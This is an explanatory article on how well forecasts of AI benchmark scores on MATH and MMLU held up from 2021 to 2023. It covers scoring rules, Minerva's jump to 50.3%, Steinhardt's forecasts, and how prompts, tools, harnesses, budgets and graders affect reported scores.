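# How accurate forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been, and how tool access changes the scores

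## What a benchmark score measures and how a forecast of it is judged

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. Since 2021, forecasters have predicted the scores that the best systems would reach by given dates, many of which have now passed. Over the same period, developers gave language models tool access, which lets them call outside programs, such as a Python interpreter or a web search, while they work on a task. A model with tools often scores differently from the same model without them. One model can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark, and anyone checking a forecast has to decide which score to compare it with.

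### MATH and MMLU

MATH is one of two benchmarks that recur in the early forecasts. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and each has one final answer. In a sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different pairs he could pick. The answer is 7, because he can take two yellows (one way) or two different colours out of four (six ways). The model writes its answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the stored answer, using rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The program does not score the reasoning, so a right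 answer counts as correct even when the model's explanation is wrong, as in one example in the paper.

They also gave six university students 20 random test problems each, to solve in one hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, or 40%. Three others solved 13, 14 and 15. A veteran of the US national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each solved 18, or 90%, and the medallist's two misses were both arithmetic slips. These scores are rough reference points, since with 20 problems a 95% interval around 18 correct answers runs from about 70% to 97%. They are also harder to compare with the scores of a model that can run code, because the students had to calculate by hand.

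The best language model of the time, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, scored 6.9%, far below even the 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if accuracy kept growing with model size at the rate they saw, a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would require new algorithms.

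MMLU came out a few months before MATH and tests a much wider range of knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%, compared with almost nothing on MATH. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where the exams publish them, and on educated guesses where they do not.

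### What a score depends on

People speak of "GPT-3's score on MMLU" as if it were a property of GPT-3, like its number of parameters. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what the phrase leaves unsaid in a formula, here slightly simplified:

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *b*, *v*, *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

*Y* is the score, *θ* is the model's ability on the day of the test, *b* is the benchmark, and *v* is its version. *p* is the prompt together with the tools and the rest of the setup, *r* is the resources the model may use, *j* is the judge or grader, and *ε* is chance. Costa calls this an accounting identity. It lists what must stay the same for two scores to be comparable, and nobody fits it to data.

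A benchmark score depends on which problems are included. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, tests models on only the 1,324 level-5 problems of MATH. This choice changes scores a lot. For example, the GPT-2 model that scored 6.9% overall solved about 15% of the level-1 problems and about 4% of those at level 5. Other omissions can be smaller and easier to miss. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because of trouble with the computing set-up.

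The prompt strongly affected early models' scores. GPT-3 got about 37.7% on MMLU when it saw only the question, and 43.9% when up to five solved examples came first. On MATH, asking the GPT-2 model to write out a solution before its answer lowered its accuracy to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in later steps. Prompt wording matters less for recent models on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

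A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Tools can also change what a benchmark measures. A model with web search may find the benchmark's questions and answers online, in which case its score reflects retrieval more than skill.

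The inference budget, *r*, is the tokens, attempts, time or money a system may spend on a task. The best evidence on its effect comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with much larger budgets than testers usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Nearly doubling it added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large.

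The two large gains should be read with caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the gain has an uncertainty of plus or minus 11.0. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was right, which doesn't happen in an ordinary exam. Without this feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. A run also earned credit if any of its many submissions was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. Still, the direction of the gains is plausible, and a low score at a small budget may only mean that the model ran out of budget.

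Graders differ too. Epoch AI has three for MATH: one compares answers as strings of characters, one checks whether they are algebraically equal, and one uses another language model to judge whether they match. Epoch AI's prompt asks for a last line that begins with "ANSWER:", and a response without that line gets no points, even if it boxes the correct answer as the 2021 rules required.

The service through which a tester reaches the model also affects the score, but Costa's formula has no separate variable for it. Some providers cut responses short or return errors that count as wrong answers. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point gap on one benchmark between two ways of calling its own model.

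The remaining term, *ε*, is luck in the choice of questions. On a test of 198 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 77% will typically score about 3 points above or below that because of this luck. On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the typical difference is 0.7 points for a model with true accuracy near 50%. A jump of tens of points on MATH is therefore not due to the choice of questions, though it may come from a change in *p* or *r*.

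### A forecast as a probability distribution

Serious forecasts of scores take the form of a probability distribution over the possible results, because a single number such as 12.7% doesn't show how surprising the forecaster would find a score of 20%. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below the median. A 90% interval normally leaves 5% of the probability below it and 5% above. The result's percentile is the share of the probability that lay below it. A result at the 50th percentile equals the median. If the result is at the 99th percentile, the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to a score that high or higher.

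A single result at the 99th percentile does not prove that a forecaster is bad, since one result in a hundred should land there. Ideally, one would check the forecaster's calibration. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* happen with relative frequency *p*. Over many questions, about half the results should exceed a calibrated forecaster's medians, and about a tenth should fall outside the 90% intervals. Calibration is hard to check for forecasts of benchmark scores because there are few of them, and one new training method can make forecasts on several benchmarks wrong in the same year, so five misses may provide little more evidence than one.

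Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. A forecaster who always gives very wide, suitably centred intervals can be calibrated without being useful. Forecasting platforms therefore use scoring rules, which turn a forecast distribution and a result into one number. Good scoring rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster can't improve her expected score by stating a distribution other than the one she believes (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). For yes-or-no questions, the standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two rules are common for a quantity such as a percentage.

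The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the actual result:

log score = ln *f*(*y*)

Here *f* is the forecast density and *y* the result, and higher is better. Many statisticians put a minus sign in front and treat lower as better, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) does, so readers have to check which convention a source follows. Writing results as fractions instead of percentages adds 4.6 to every log score, so a score means little by itself, and only differences between forecasts of the same question are informative.

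The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with thresholds. For every possible score *x*, the forecast implies a probability *F*(*x*) that the result will be *x* or lower. Afterwards the result either was or was not that low, which gives a 1 or a 0. The CRPS squares the gap and adds up the squares over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "Will the result be at or below this value?" A lower CRPS is better. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) notes that the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, here percentage points, and that if a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS equals the distance between that value and the result.

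### A worked example

In a 2021 forecasting contest, the median forecast for the MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7, and the result was 50.3. In an invented example based on these figures, two forecasters share that median and both use a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, one with a standard deviation *σ* of 5 points and the other of 15. The normal distribution is only a convenience, and with a *σ* of 15 it puts about a fifth of the probability on scores below zero, which are impossible.

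The result lies 37.6 points above the median, so for the narrow forecast it is *z* = 37.6/5 = 7.52 standard deviations out. The log score is −ln 5 − ½ ln(2π) − 7.52²/2, or about −30.8, and nearly all of that comes from the last term. For the CRPS of a normal forecast Jordan and colleagues give a closed form:

CRPS = *σ*[*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π]

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. This far above the mean, Φ is almost 1 and φ is almost 0, so the formula gives 5 × (7.52 − 0.56), or about 34.8 points. The table also shows the score for the wide forecast, and the scores both forecasts would have received if the result had been exactly 12.7.

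| Standard deviation | 90% interval | Log score, result 50.3 | CRPS, result 50.3 | Log score, result 12.7 | CRPS, result 12.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 to 20.9 | −30.8 | 34.8 | −2.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 | −12.0 to 37.4 | −6.8 | 29.2 | −3.6 | 3.5 |

Neither forecaster did well. But the wide forecast gave a result of 50.3 or more a chance of about 1 in 160, which makes it an ordinary bad miss, while the narrow one gave it about 1 in 36 trillion. No careful person would accept a bet at those odds on the progress of a young technology. Under the log score, the narrow forecaster does 1.1 better than the wide one when the median is exactly right and 24 worse when it is this wrong, so she would need about 22 perfect hits to make up for one such miss. Under the CRPS she does only 5.6 points worse, because the distance from the median accounts for most of both scores. Narrowness is not a fault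 in itself, since both rules favour the narrow forecast if the result lands within about seven and a half points of 12.7.

The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose a third invented forecaster gives a median of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. Her CRPS of 19.2 is the best of the three because her median was closest to the result, but her log score of −53.1 is the worst because she gave that result almost no probability. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such differences between proper rules as unavoidable when forecasts are imperfect, and advise choosing a rule to suit the purpose. The log score seems more relevant for someone who wants a warning of sudden jumps.

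### The best reported score

Most of these forecasts concern the state of the art, the best score that anyone has credibly reported by a given date. That score depends on what gets published as well as on what AI systems can do. A system that could have scored 40% doesn't affect the record if nobody runs it on the test, or if its developer keeps the result private. The record can then jump in a day when a paper appears, even though the ability behind it grew over months. Finding a model's highest score can also require a large testing budget, so few groups can do it, and they are often the ones selling the model.

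Selection can also make a record too high. If ten groups each tested equally able models once on independent sets of 198 questions, and only the highest score became the record, that record would on average be 4 to 5 points too high by chance. With sets of 5,000 problems, the excess would be about one point. Deliberate exaggeration by developers seems to be a smaller problem. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely. But GPQA is a simple multiple-choice test, so this agreement is weak evidence about tests where the harness matters, and lists of records often mix scores from different set-ups. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores gathered from outside sources, including those for MMLU, generally do not come from a common harness.

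Whoever writes a forecasting question has to settle these matters beforehand in its resolution criteria, the written rules for choosing which reported result will be used to judge the forecast. Costa thinks a dated forecast should name the benchmark and its version, the exact model, the harness, the tools, the grader and the budget. Few people could have foreseen in 2021 that all of these would matter, and a question that specifies only the best accuracy on MATH leaves open, for instance, whether a model may use a calculator. If the criteria don't mention tools, a forecaster has to predict both how good the models will become and what the person resolving the question will accept as a score.

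## The 2021 forecasts and the jump to 50.3% on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley who had helped create MATH, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a model recognises what happens in short videos. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures how accurately a model classifies small images after an attacker has altered them to fool it.

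Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates. Participants entered a probability distribution for each date, and Hypermind typically pays according to a proper scoring rule.

When the forecasts were made in 2021, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' combined median was 12.7% for June 2022, about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. They expected progress to speed up, from about 6 percentage points in the first year to 21 in the last. Steinhardt found these forecasts surprisingly high. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but he could not see how they had arrived at their numbers.

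Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest and published his predictions, thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to the crowd. Lifland considered MATH extremely challenging and predicted slower progress than the crowd did on all four benchmarks.

### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Median forecast (%) | Result (%) | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
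| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 | Yes |

The score of 50.3% on MATH almost reached the median forecast for 2025, three years early. In a talk to a workshop on mathematical reasoning, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress as much faster than predicted.

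The number of misses is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would still see two or more fall outside her 90% intervals about 5% of the time. They probably weren't independent, since MATH and MMLU both test language models. The size of the MATH miss is much harder to explain as bad luck.

Steinhardt also noticed that adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. He found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI systems were quickly becoming more capable but only slowly becoming more robust. But this was only one benchmark, and its result was inside the forecasters' interval, so the contest is stronger evidence of fast progress in capability than of slow progress in robustness.

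### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built it by further training PaLM, Google's general language model, on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). They did this with three sizes of PaLM, which had 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The training collection was 118 gigabytes, according to Google Research's *Minerva*. They kept the mathematical notation when they cleaned the web pages, so the training data included whole formulas.

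At test time, the prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the model wrote out its own solution to a fifth before giving a final answer. For the headline score, the largest model did this 64 times for each problem and submitted the most common answer, a method called majority vote. If 20 of the 64 solutions end in 12 and no other answer comes up more than 9 times, the model submits 12, even though more than two thirds of its attempts gave a different answer. The method works because incorrect solutions usually vary more in their final answers than correct ones do.

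Minerva had no calculator, Python interpreter or other tool. The graders used algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, but this added only about one point to its score.

Lewkowycz and colleagues report MATH scores at each stage for all three sizes, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes:

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | After mathematical training, one answer | After training, majority vote |
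|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The mathematical training added 24.8 points to the largest model's score, and the majority vote added another 16.7. The training also let the smallest Minerva, with one answer per problem, beat a general model more than 60 times its size. Practice on MATH itself doesn't explain the gain, since the smallest Minerva's score fell slightly, to about 13%, when the researchers went on to train it on MATH's own practice problems.

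Increasing size alone had less effect. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added only 7.3 points to PaLM's score, but 19.5 points once the models had the mathematical training. Because size and training each increase the other's effect, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. The comparison may also understate the effect of size, because the 540-billion-parameter model was trained on only about a quarter as much of the technical text as the 62-billion-parameter one.

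The table doesn't show the effect of writing out solutions, because every model had the same prompt with worked examples. In 2021, the GPT-2 model did slightly worse on MATH when it wrote out its steps. Minerva's results suggest that this had changed by 2022, but the paper has no MATH score for Minerva without the steps.

The 62-billion-parameter model's score also depended heavily on how answers were counted. It got 27.6% with one answer per problem, 43.4% with a majority vote, and 84.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts gave the right answer. Some successes under the last rule were lucky guesses with bad reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the score would still be more than 68% without them. They preferred the majority vote partly because it is less open to such luck. A majority vote also doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

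Memorisation may also have raised the score, as some MATH problems are available online. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the most agreement among its attempts, and searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar text. They read the 250 closest passages and found none of the problems. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Both checks were small, and neither used the model that set the record. Still, the general PaLM model had scored only 8.8%, so memorised answers would have had to come mostly from the new training text, where the search found none of the problems.

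### Why the forecasts were so far off

The 2022 result depended heavily on the date Google announced Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best score published before theirs, not counting another group's results on 90 of the problems, which they considered hard to compare. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the question would probably have resolved at 6.9%, and the forecasters' 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence.

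The published record was also lower than what existing models could score. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1% with one answer per problem. That was above the median forecast for June 2022, but it wasn't the record because nobody had published it yet.

A day's delay would have changed only the first of the four forecasts, though. Steinhardt's *Forecasting AI overview* reports that the Hypermind forecasters underpredicted progress again in the second year. Their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% in January 2025. Metaculus had its own resolution criteria, but they are unlikely to account for most of a gap of more than 40 points.

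Hypermind's software also caused some of the overconfidence by capping the standard deviation that forecasters could enter, with a cap that varied by question. Lifland complained about this when he made his forecasts, and in his notes on MMLU he asked why the maximum was so low. After the results came in, he estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been less restrictive.

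He did not make the same excuse for MATH, because his forecast for June 2022 hadn't reached the cap on width. He would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves, such as a narrow one around the expected score and a broad one for surprises. Even then, he thought it about 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. The cap also can't explain why the median was so low.

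Perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. Each benchmark had 60 to 70 participants, so its $5,000 prize pool came to about $80 per person, or $20 per forecast date. Less was at stake for June 2022, because the prizes grew with the time horizon. The contest offered $3,000 for that year across six questions, two of them about computing power. If the questions shared it equally, the average participant stood to win about $8 for the 2022 MATH forecast. Lifland pointed out that a fixed prize pool also discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, since anyone who helped a rival reduced their own winnings. Steinhardt later said that these forecasters seemed not to be especially good at AI questions, or else hadn't tried hard enough.

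Steinhardt had a second forecast that was less open to these objections. He had paid Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first places in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of INFER, a forecasting tournament. Steinhardt picked the team for its record and its interest in AI, paid a high hourly rate, and used software that allowed distributions of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast, so the team had given only about a 25% chance to a score at least that high in 2026, four years after Minerva.

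This is good evidence that better pay and better software would not have been enough, but it doesn't show how badly Samotsvety would have done on the 2022 question. A record can't fall, so they should have given a score of 50.3% by June 2022 a chance of no more than 25%. Steinhardt presumed it was much lower. For example, if they had thought the record was equally likely to pass 50% in any of the five years to 2026, they would have given the first year a chance of about 5%. Lifland was also a member of Samotsvety, so the team's forecast may not be fully independent of his.

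The lack of earlier attempts on MATH seems to deserve more weight than the cap or the prizes. When the contest opened, researchers had published results for only a few versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, all between 3.0% and 6.9%. The papers that popularized step-by-step prompting and majority voting came out after the forecasts closed. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued that forecasters should have spread their probability much more widely when so little had been tried. He thought even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight.

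Evans also suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, close to what happened on MATH. One example chosen in hindsight can't show how often scores rise this fast, and progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slow. But Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, agreed that he had paid too little attention to the history of new language benchmarks. Models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in about a year and a half. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. Despite missing badly on both MATH and MMLU, Lifland finished near the middle of the 2022 round, 70th of 146.

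The MATH paper itself gave forecasters a more specific reason to doubt that model size would determine how fast scores rose. Hendrycks and colleagues had made their own collection of mathematical exercises, and a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that was trained on it scored 5.4%. A GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters that was not trained on the exercises scored 5.6%. The extra mathematical text had made up for a roughly 130-fold difference in size. Both scores were very low, however, so a forecast based on them would have been risky.

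Minerva's scores fit this explanation. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the step-by-step prompt but no extra mathematical training, scored 8.8%, below the median forecast of 12.7%. The mathematical training raised the score to 33.6%, slightly above the median forecast for 2024, and the majority vote raised it to 50.3%. The forecasters were not far wrong about the larger general model, but they underestimated the chance that someone would train one on mathematics and find a better way to choose among its answers.

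### Whether researchers would have done better

Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had thought their forecasts were too high, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he added that other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

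He acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal, because researchers had not registered predictions that anyone could check. People who had just built a deliberately hard test may have been more pessimistic about it than their colleagues. The anecdotes are also a poor guide to what researchers inside Google expected, since some of those researchers could see results before publication.

The MATH paper extrapolated that, without new algorithms, a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40%, but it did not forecast when a model would reach that score. Fifteen months later, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% with majority voting, using about 10^24 times fewer parameters. Steinhardt, a co-author of the paper, invited researchers to register forecasts for the following year and soon published his own.

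## How the 2022 forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad turned out

Steinhardt made his own forecast in July 2022, about two weeks after Google announced Minerva. He spent one hour on it with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first forecasts, discussed them and revised them. He published the reasoning and the numbers in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* so he could later check whether he had been right for the right reasons.

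The questions were about the best scores on MATH and MMLU as of 30 June 2023. For MATH, developers could train a model in any way that did not use the test set, and the score had to appear in a paper or an official announcement. The rules did not mention calculators. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases himself, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy" because he was also forecasting the result.

### Steinhardt's forecast for MATH

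Steinhardt first considered how Minerva could still be improved. The largest improvement was a better way of choosing among its answers. The 62-billion-parameter model would have scored about 25 points higher than it did by majority vote if it had always picked a correct, soundly reasoned answer when its 256 attempts included one. Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points.

Steinhardt guessed that more mathematical training text would add about 5 points, though his group estimated that Minerva had already used most of the mathematics in online research papers. Better step-by-step prompting might add 3 to 5 points, or possibly 10. Training a model of PaLM's size on more text could add another 4. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that developers were training large models on too little text, and Steinhardt estimated that correcting this would help as much as making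 PaLM four times larger. Minerva's score had risen 7 points with an 8.7-fold increase in size, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, so a fourfold increase should add roughly 4. A larger model might add a couple more points, if a developer were willing to pay for it.

Steinhardt expected only some of the improvements to happen, so he did not simply add these numbers up. He thought a large organisation that tried to beat the record had a 75% chance of gaining at least 14 points, a 50% chance of at least 21 and a 20% chance of at least 28.

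Steinhardt considered calculators separately. In Google's paper on PaLM, a calculator had raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 4 points. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try a calculator on MATH in the following year if at least one industry lab published a paper focused on mathematics. His group also estimated that calculation errors accounted for about 30% of Minerva's mistakes, or 15 points, and he thought these were probably fairly easy to fix. He did not explain how the 4 points fit with the 15, and he left calculators out of his ranked list of likely gains.

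His second approach used the historical rate. The record had gone from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he worked out as 2.9 points a month. At that rate it would reach 85.1% a year later. But on other benchmarks a large early gain had usually been followed by slower ones, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast:

50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71%

The interval was nearly 16 months, so the rate was closer to 2.7 points a month, but this lowers the estimate by only about one point. A more serious problem is that the rate came from a single jump. The list of improvements had also given a median of 71%, but the two approaches weren't independent, so their agreement is weaker support. Steinhardt chose the mild slowdown partly because he saw so many improvements left to make.

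He also estimated the chance of no significant progress. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 in which a language model had set records across many tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. For major papers on mathematics he assumed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of neither, but both kinds of paper are probably scarce in the same years, and a new language model might not be tested on MATH at all, so he settled on 12%.

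He combined all this by intuition and got a median of 71%. He then saw that the Metaculus median was 74% and moved his own to 73%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. Hypermind's median was lower, at 64.1%.

### The forecast for MMLU

Researchers had worked on MMLU for longer and progress had been steadier, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. He estimated past progress at 1.2 points a month and assumed it would continue at 75% of that speed, which gives 10.8 points over the year.

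Steinhardt started his MMLU forecast from 74.2%, above the official record of 67.5% set by Chinchilla. Minerva had scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla had scored only 54.9%. These make up 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would gain a third of the difference, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla's overall score. Nobody had built such a model, but Steinhardt gave about a 65% chance that someone would within the year. Adding the trend to 74.2% gave him an estimate of 85%, and adding about 5 points for other improvements instead gave 79.2%. After allowing for an 18% chance of no new record-setting language model, he chose a median of 82%, with a 25% chance of a score above 89%.

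Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Jacob Steinhardt said at the time that this seemed too low, because he thought developers could score higher by combining two existing models. By October 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%.

### The results in June 2023

MATH resolved at 69.6%, a score from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by OpenAI researchers who had given GPT-4 further training in mathematics. MMLU resolved at 86.4%, which was GPT-4's own score. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast.

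*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites these percentiles as a case of forecasters underestimating progress again. This is true of Steinhardt's MMLU forecast, but he and the Metaculus crowd expected slightly more progress on MATH than the official record showed. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, below the median.

The official record of 69.6% came from a majority vote among answers, but *Let's Verify Step by Step* also reported a higher score using a verifier, a second model trained to rate each step of a solution. The researchers submitted the answer whose solution the verifier rated highest. Steinhardt puts the gain over majority vote at about 10 points. This score didn't count because the forecasting question's rules forbade any use of the test set in training, and the researchers had trained the verifier on solutions to 4,500 of MATH's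 5,000 test problems, keeping only the other 500 for the test.

The researchers scored the verifier on 500 held-out problems that it was not trained on, so the rule excluded a result that many researchers would accept as a fair measurement. If it had counted, the MATH result would have been in the high 70s, around the 65th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The eligibility rule therefore determines whether he slightly overestimated or slightly underestimated progress on MATH.

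### Were his reasons right?

Steinhardt compared the improvements he had listed with what he thought had produced the gain on MATH. The last column contains his guesses, because OpenAI had published few details about how it trained GPT-4.

| Source of improvement | Forecast in July 2022 (points) | Estimate in August 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among answers | 8, up to 25 | 0 (the gain of about 10 was ineligible) |
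| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training text | not listed | 2 |

The estimates add up to 18 points, and the actual gain was 19.3. Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great". He had identified most of the main sources of the gain but had forgotten that a larger model would usually come with more training text. He had also not considered that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI used only 1.5 billion tokens of specialised mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

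The 8 points for step-by-step reasoning are the least certain entry. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept those with correct final answers, and trained the model on them. They wanted its solutions to be easier to split into steps and didn't intend to teach it new skills. Steinhardt thought the training had raised accuracy anyway, because a similar method had taken another model from 74% to 82% on GSM8K. But GSM8K consists of easy word problems, and a gain there may not carry over to MATH's competition problems. In 2022 he had expected the gain to come from better prompts, so if his estimate is correct, he was right about its size but probably wrong about its source.

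The row with 4 in both columns is also weak evidence, because the second figure appears to be copied from the first. The audit shows that his list plausibly explains the gain, but it can't confirm how much each item contributed.

Steinhardt had expected general improvements to language models to matter most on MMLU, and GPT-4's record score is consistent with that. OpenAI obtained the score by putting five solved examples in the prompt, without step-by-step reasoning or a search for relevant documents. Steinhardt had also predicted better step-by-step prompting, which he counted as a near miss because the methods existed but nobody had published an MMLU score for GPT-4 that used them.

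### Which forecasters did best

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd first and himself a close second. Metaculus had expected a little more progress than he had, and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. He ranked Hypermind last because the MMLU result was far outside its forecast. On MATH, he thought Hypermind had done better than he had, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. Hypermind's forecasters also had more time, since their questions stayed open until 14 August 2022, four weeks after he published his forecasts.

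One participant in the Hypermind contest later wrote, in a comment on Steinhardt's results, that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So at least some of the people asked to predict the 2023 record had access to that score beforehand.

Steinhardt ranked two groups between the winners and Hypermind, both from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts ranked above superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on earlier questions. Both placements were provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, and the 2024 results were not yet known. Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 instead. A result should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score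 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts, the chances were 15% and 30%.

The superforecasters' first-round forecast for MATH looked even worse. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva scored that summer. The experts did not make this mistake, but Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva before the first round closed.

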